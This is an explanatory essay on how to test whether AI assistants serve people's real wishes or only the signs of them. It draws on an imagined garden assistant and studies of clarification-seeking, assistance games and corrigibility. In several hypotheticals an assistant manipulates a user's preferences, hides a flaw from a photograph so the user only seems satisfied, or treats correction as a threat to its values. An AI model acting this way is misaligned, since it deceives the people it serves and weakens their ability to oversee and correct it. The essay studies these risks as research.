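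Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing it separately on parts of the task, such as finding the height of a single block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before building its towers. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Telling one of them to "really go for it" helped, but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

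The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in one long conversation, so the longer text of the larger task wasn't the main cause of their worse performance on it. But developers may have trained the models to be quick and brief, which could conflict with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, not any goals the models had from training. All the models they tested are also well behind current ones.

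The results have some bearing on deference because the goal in the prompt was still something that somebody wanted. An assistant that tests the soil carefully when Mara asks for a moisture reading, but pokes it once when she asks it to get the bed ready, is putting less effort into the second request than it could. It may be treating "get the bed ready" as an act to perform, or it may think she would prefer to have the bed ready soon. A perfect score wouldn't settle the matter either, since a model could use all its abilities to build a tall tower because it wanted to comply or because it wanted somebody to have one.

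Another way to test whether an outcome matters to a model is to make the outcome depend on how well the model works. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* described a test of this kind. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a similar test on seven models, with added controls that help to interpret the results. The models chose between pairs of outcomes consistently enough that a ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the others. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from near the top or near the bottom of its ranking.

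Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. But when Zhou and Ackerman held the outcome fixed and directly appealed for effort, the judges preferred the work 76.8% of the time, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations. So the models could do better work, and the judges could recognize it.

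The models responded when someone asked them to try harder, but not when trying harder would supposedly save more of the lives they had seemed to value. This seems to fit deference to wishes about acts, but consequences also had some influence. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work done with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. The models may have held back to prevent the harm, or the harmful text may have triggered a weaker form of the refusals they learned in training.

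The experiment is a less direct test of de dicto caring than it might seem. The outcomes came from each model's own ranking, and the user had asked for a winning entry whichever outcome was at stake. An assistant that cared only about giving its user what they wanted would have no reason to work harder for one outcome than for the other. Such an assistant might also have doubted that any sponsor existed.

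A more direct test would make the quality of the work matter to the user without the user knowing. Mara might ask for a quick note to her gardening club, thinking it a formality, when the assistant has already seen a notice that the club will use these notes to decide who keeps a plot. She can't be reached before the deadline. Two hasty lines would be enough to do what she asked, so if the assistant writes a careful letter without being told to, it is at least responding to what she stands to lose.

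## Tests that separate a person's wishes from the signs of them

An assistant that writes Mara a careful letter without being told to is guessing what she would want. It can only infer this from signs, such as her requests, her past orders and the way she looks at the roses, and these can mislead. So there is a further dispute about whether its behavior depends on what people want or only on what they seem to want.

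Misleading signs alone can't distinguish B from C. If a neighbor forges a note in which Mara asks for daisies, both systems will plant them while they believe the note. Once they discover the forgery, B will stop as readily as C, because Mara no longer seems to want daisies. An inferred wish already takes account of all the evidence a system has, so B and C can differ only in how they treat evidence they don't yet have but could get.

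Now suppose the note is real but rain has smudged it. The word begins with "da", and the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance it is "daisies" and a 20% chance it is "dahlias", so Mara seems to want daisies. B plants daisies, which is all its disposition requires. It would plant dahlias if it learned that she wanted those, but its disposition gives it no reason to find out. C wants Mara to get the flowers she wants, and planting daisies now has a 20% chance of giving her the wrong ones, so C has a reason to phone her.

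### When a question is worth asking

C shouldn't phone about everything, because questions take up Mara's time. Suppose that getting her wish right is worth *V* to her, that getting it wrong is worth nothing, and that a question costs her *c* but always brings a reliable answer. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability *p*, acting now is worth *pV* on average, and asking first is worth *V* − *c*. Asking pays when *V* − *c* is greater than *pV*, which is the same as:

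*p* < 1 − *c*/*V*

If *V* is 10 and *c* is 1, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If the flowers are for a wedding and *V* is 100, it should ask unless it is at least 99% sure.

| Value of success, *V* | Cost of asking, *c* | Ask if less sure than | What C does when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% | Plants |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | Asks |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | Plants |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | Asks |

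The test is whether an assistant adjusts when it asks to the stakes and the penalty for asking, in combinations it never met in training. If every success in training was worth 10 and every question carried a penalty of 1, the assistant may have learned a habit of asking whenever it is less than 90% sure. This habit would look exactly like C's calculation during training. But when 95% sure, the assistant would plant the wedding flowers without asking, while C would ask. As a consistency check, an assistant that weighs the penalty against the stakes should ask equally often in the first and third rows of the table, which have the same threshold.

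Real answers can be vague or wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) allows for this. It considers a robot that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and asking a question adds 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. If they are right 80% of the time, the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8. Asking is better when the diagnoses are right less than about 59% of the time. This threshold rises to 82% if a question adds only 1, and if a question adds 10, the robot should never ask.

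A question is also worthless if no answer would change what the assistant does. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's value as the expected worth of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the worth of the best choice now. If the nursery has only daisies left and Mara needs the bed filled today, asking whether she wrote "dahlias" has no value, however unsure the assistant is. This case is a useful control, because an assistant that asks out of habit when in doubt would phone her anyway.

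A skeptic could reply that a developer might train B on thousands of combinations of stakes and inconvenience until its questions fitted the formula. But to fit it in new situations, B would have to estimate how much each mistake would matter to Mara and how much each interruption would bother her. It would then be hard to maintain that B responds only to what she seems to want. A better objection is that Pascal would ask careful questions too, because his fear of hell gives him every reason to check his translation of the Bible. Well-chosen questions show that a system has a stake in being right about someone's wishes, but it could have that stake out of self-interest.

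### Machines that serve preferences they don't know

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, but at the start only the person knows those preferences. This gives the machine a reason to seek evidence about them without being told to. Its objective is always to get the person as much as possible of what they want, and only its estimate of what they want changes. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't want the robot itself to want coffee. In the terms used here, its concern should be de dicto.

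"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example of how a sign can differ from a preference. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.52 and she considers only her own two items, she will make two paperclips, since they are worth slightly more. A robot that expects her to act this way, and initially considers every θ equally likely, will conclude that θ is probably well above a half and make 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, less than the 50 she would have gotten from 50 of each. She does better to make one of each herself. That pair is worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips, but by making it she can show the robot that she has no strong preference. Both she and the robot gain when it understands her, so they both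 have a reason to cooperate in teaching it what she wants.

For years, researchers could solve such games only when there were few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with far more, set in the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change either of them makes to a block, and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

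A standard model-free method built almost nothing, apparently because its early guesses were mostly wrong and it learned to avoid acting. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict both the plan and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to search through possible futures. Its assistant built about 27% of the house, and with its help a simulated person had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200. Real people rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

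The assistant treated that one broken block as evidence about the whole plan, so it did more than obey a command. But it did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search and let the network choose actions directly. Training had apparently built the results of planning into the network's immediate responses, so a skeptic could call those responses very good habits. The assistant also didn't face the asking test, because it could only move around and place or break blocks. The experiment shows that training can produce a system that serves a goal it has to infer, but it doesn't show why the system serves that goal.

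Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training discourages chatbots from asking questions, because people rate single responses and a question usually helps only later in the conversation. They propose training language models on whole conversations with simulated users who have a task in mind, and scoring the models by whether the task gets done. A coding assistant could face tests that the user never sees, which would reward it for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. A system trained this way would score higher by fulfilling the user's wish than by satisfying the visible signs of it, though it might still care only about the score.

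### How often language models ask, and when

People don't follow the formula exactly either. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 118 people how likely they would be to act or to ask for clarification in imagined situations. In one, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. When the stakes were higher, a mistake might mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Higher stakes raised it by only about 4 points. Although the situations were imagined, the answers suggest that people who share a friend's goal still rely partly on a simple rule of asking when unsure. Imperfect sensitivity to stakes is therefore weak evidence that an assistant doesn't care.

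Language models rarely ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognize that a question is ambiguous, yet 80% to 95% of their responses answer it without asking. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. This isn't necessarily a sign of indifference to what the user meant, since *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom ask about ambiguous language either. They tended to act first and then check that they had done the right thing, which is sensible when a mistake is easy to undo. In that comparison, models designed to reason at length asked more than other models.

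How often a model asks questions is less informative than whether it adjusts them to the stakes and to the burden of interrupting the person. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask a simulated user for missing information while it worked. It completed 64.9% of the steps checked when the user was a supervisor and 56% when the user was a busy executive, but each question to the executive improved its results more than each question to the supervisor. It seems to have saved its questions for when they mattered, but its instructions said to interrupt the executive only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, so it may just have been complying with a wish about when to be interrupted. A better test would mention only that Mara is in a job interview, or that the flowers are for a wedding, and leave the assistant to work out what that means for whether to ask.

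When models have to work it out, they often do badly. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions worth 1 point each. A model could answer by itself or give up points to use an expert's answer. At the largest deduction, even a correct expert answer left the model with at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own scored 0. All seven still consulted the expert, between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. Four of them asked for help more often when it carried a small deduction than when it carried none, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

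The models asked for help more when they were less confident. But when asking carried no penalty and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, how often they asked changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points, although the scoring rules implied an increase of 42 to 72. The models seem to have been responding to doubt rather than judging whether help was worth having. Poor arithmetic could explain part of this. On a purely numerical version of the choice, they picked the better option 58.5% to 69% of the time, and much more often when You and colleagues gave them both expected scores. The seven models were also fairly small, and step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Still, in a wider comparison of 46 models, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time when the penalty for asking was highest.

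Pathak and Krishna found the same insensitivity in six open models that work with images. They raised the penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10, which should have stopped the models from asking. Three models asked almost every time, whatever the penalty, and one asked only 19% to 29% of the time even when the penalty was low. Another asked in 11% or 89% of cases, depending on how the prompt described the decision. Pathak and Krishna didn't test the strongest current models, which may do better.

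You and colleagues also showed how far training can make models appear to have good judgment. They trained three models to ask when asking was worthwhile, and on new questions the models lost 59% to 87% fewer points through bad choices. The improvement extended to combinations of price and accuracy that weren't in the training. However, the models became less consistent across situations in which asking was worth exactly the same. Comparing the first and third rows of the table tests this consistency.

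A comparison model is even more useful to a skeptic. It was trained with the waiting charge held fixed, so its examples couldn't teach it to respond to changes in that charge. Its losses still fell by 51%, compared with 80% for the same model after the full training. When You and colleagues charged for answering without asking, instead of for asking, it did worse than before training, as we would expect if it had mostly learned to ask less. In a test that kept the original charges, this habit would have looked like weighing the charges.

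Adding the calculation from outside can also produce good questions. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate what a user might want and how each answer would change that estimate, while a separate procedure weighed the value of each question against a penalty for asking it. The researchers thus supplied the reason to use the models' estimates. With the same penalty per question, the combined system asked more questions before diagnosing an illness, where success was worth 10, than before guessing an animal, where it was worth 1. Telling the models to ask when necessary gave less consistent results.

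Even a well-timed question to Mara is imperfect evidence, because she knows that the assistant asked. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that answering an assistant's questions may itself make people feel understood. If it does, training on people's ratings could reward questions for how considerate they seem. An experimenter could avoid this problem by letting the assistant look in Mara's planting diary, which she has said it may read, without anyone knowing whether it looked. Reading the diary would earn the assistant no credit, but an assistant that wants to get her flowers right would still read it before planting for the wedding.

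### Making wishes easier to satisfy

Assistance games, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined them, assume that the person's preferences stay fixed, but Mara's change, and the assistant can influence them. C already appeared to have a reason to talk her into wanting daisies, which almost never fail. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to work out when an agent has such a reason.

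An agent has a *response incentive* for a variable if, under every best strategy, some change in the variable would change what the agent does. It has an *instrumental control incentive* if it can do better by influencing the variable, which requires a causal path from its decision, through the variable, to something it values. A thermometer reading might change whether the assistant covers the seedlings, but warming the thermometer by hand wouldn't protect them.

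B and C both respond to Mara's wishes, but only C can have a reason to control them. Suppose C wants the garden in May to match whatever she wants in May. She currently wants tulips, which have a 60% chance of growing in her soil, while daisies have a 95% chance. If C has an 80% chance of talking her into daisies, trying to persuade her raises the chance of a match from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. C's advice would make the match it values more likely by changing what she wants. B has no such reason to persuade her, because it isn't trying to make her wishes easy to satisfy.

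If C cares about what Mara wants *now*, it instead behaves like the version of D that drops old concerns, which gains nothing by persuading her but has some reason to hide the lily catalog. An agent that cares about whatever wishes people come to have has a reason to steer them toward wishes that are easy to satisfy, while one that cares about their present wishes has a reason to keep those wishes from changing.

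Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the system could gain by making users more emotional. Their solution is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the *original* user would have made. In the garden example, this would mean judging the flowers by what Mara would have wanted if the assistant hadn't influenced her. If her sister or a walk in the park changed her mind, that change would still count. A reader's comment on Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) proposes a similar rule, under which wishes that an AI produces by manipulation don't count. Manipulation is hard to distinguish from acceptable influence, because even honest advice about the soil influences what Mara wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*,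 think it is unclear what alignment with a person means once their preferences change, and would rather align an AI with the standards of a good assistant.

An influence test would give the assistant a chance to change Mara's mind, sometimes toward daisies, which are easier to grow than tulips, and sometimes toward a flower that is no easier. If it promoted the alternative only when that made success more likely, this would be evidence that it pursues her satisfaction, since an assistant that only complies has no reason to treat the two flowers differently. Openly explaining that daisies suit her soil would not be sinister. If it never tried to influence her, we would learn much less, because it could be B, a C that cares about her present wishes, or a C that has noticed that she dislikes being steered.

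A skeptic could explain even selective persuasion as a habit. Training may have rewarded the assistant when users ended up pleased, and users who asked for easy things were pleased more often. The skeptic can draw on Ward and colleagues, who distinguish incentives, which concern what the best strategies would gain from controlling something, from intentions, which concern an agent's reasons for choosing its strategy. To show that the assistant intended to make Mara easier to satisfy, an experimenter would have to check that it stopped promoting daisies once it learned that a new fertilizer made tulips just as reliable.

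By the same reasoning, a more direct test is to let the assistant influence only the signs. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people who rate an AI's answers can be fooled, so training on ratings can reward deception. Suppose Mara is abroad and will judge the garden from one photograph, which the assistant can take from an angle that hides a bare patch. A system that wants her to seem satisfied has a reason to do this, but one that wants her to have the garden she asked for gains nothing by it and may lose her help in fixing the patch. Choosing that angle would therefore be good evidence that signs govern the assistant's behavior. An honest photograph would be weaker evidence that it cares what she wants, because it might have a separate habit of honesty or might just take every photograph from the same spot.

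### Correcting its own mistakes about deference

One test is whether an assistant does anything about a fault in its deference that the person hasn't noticed. For example, B's records might show that it acts on wishes Mara writes down but often overlooks those she mentions in conversation.

Christiano's essay gives a reason to expect that an agent that wants to serve someone would help correct its own idea of what that person wants. He calls an AI *corrigible* if, among other things, it helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes. He argues that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still tell that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate, so it will help to improve itself and try to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences. Christiano concludes that developers only need to get an AI's values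 close enough to right for the AI to help with the rest.

Christiano describes the argument as not at all formal. It requires the agent to care about the overseer's preferences rather than its current estimate of them, which matters for the test. An assistant that had decided Mara's deepest wish was for a tidy garden, and now cared about tidiness directly, would treat a correction as a threat to tidiness. Christiano accepts that an agent might be corrigible only because it thinks this serves long-term values it shares with its overseer. In that case, he says, a slight difference in values could make the two adversaries.

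In an upkeep test, the assistant would come across evidence of a fault while doing something else, without having been told to look for faults. It can't retrain itself, but it could tell Mara, keep a list of what she says in conversation, or report the problem to its developer. Fixing the fault should take some effort, such as an hour the assistant would otherwise spend planting. The test also needs two controls. One is a harmless quirk that isn't worth an hour to fix, such as always watering the beds in alphabetical order. The other is a supposed improvement that would make the assistant quicker but less attentive to her wishes.

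If the assistant dealt with the fault, ignored the quirk and warned Mara about the supposed improvement, this would favor the view that it cares whether it serves her well, because separate habits would give it no reason to treat the three differently. If it did nothing about the fault, that would favor the habit explanation, provided it had understood the records. An assistant that changed itself without telling anyone would be harder to classify, since a deferential one should let Mara or its developer decide.

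The skeptic can answer that upkeep is only more compliance. Mara would obviously want the assistant to hear what she says, so a system that does whatever she seems to want will fix the fault for the same reason it plants tulips. Christiano's own account makes this reply easier. He imagines an AI that turns off when its overseer presses the button simply because the overseer prefers it, and he expects the AI to support correction for the same reason. But if B's disposition covers wishes Mara has never expressed, about faults she doesn't know exist, B has to look for differences between what she seems to want and what she does want, so its disposition no longer depends only on what she seems to want.

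Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer with a test. As Christiano reports it, an AI that seems corrigible while less capable than people might behave in extreme and unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the principle of corrigibility once it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how an AI reasons rather than be a principle it reconsiders. He also grants that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures in what the AI learned. Hubinger's duckling would have this problem if it had followed the wrong animal since it hatched. Noticing when it fell behind and working hard to keep up would only make it better at following that animal.
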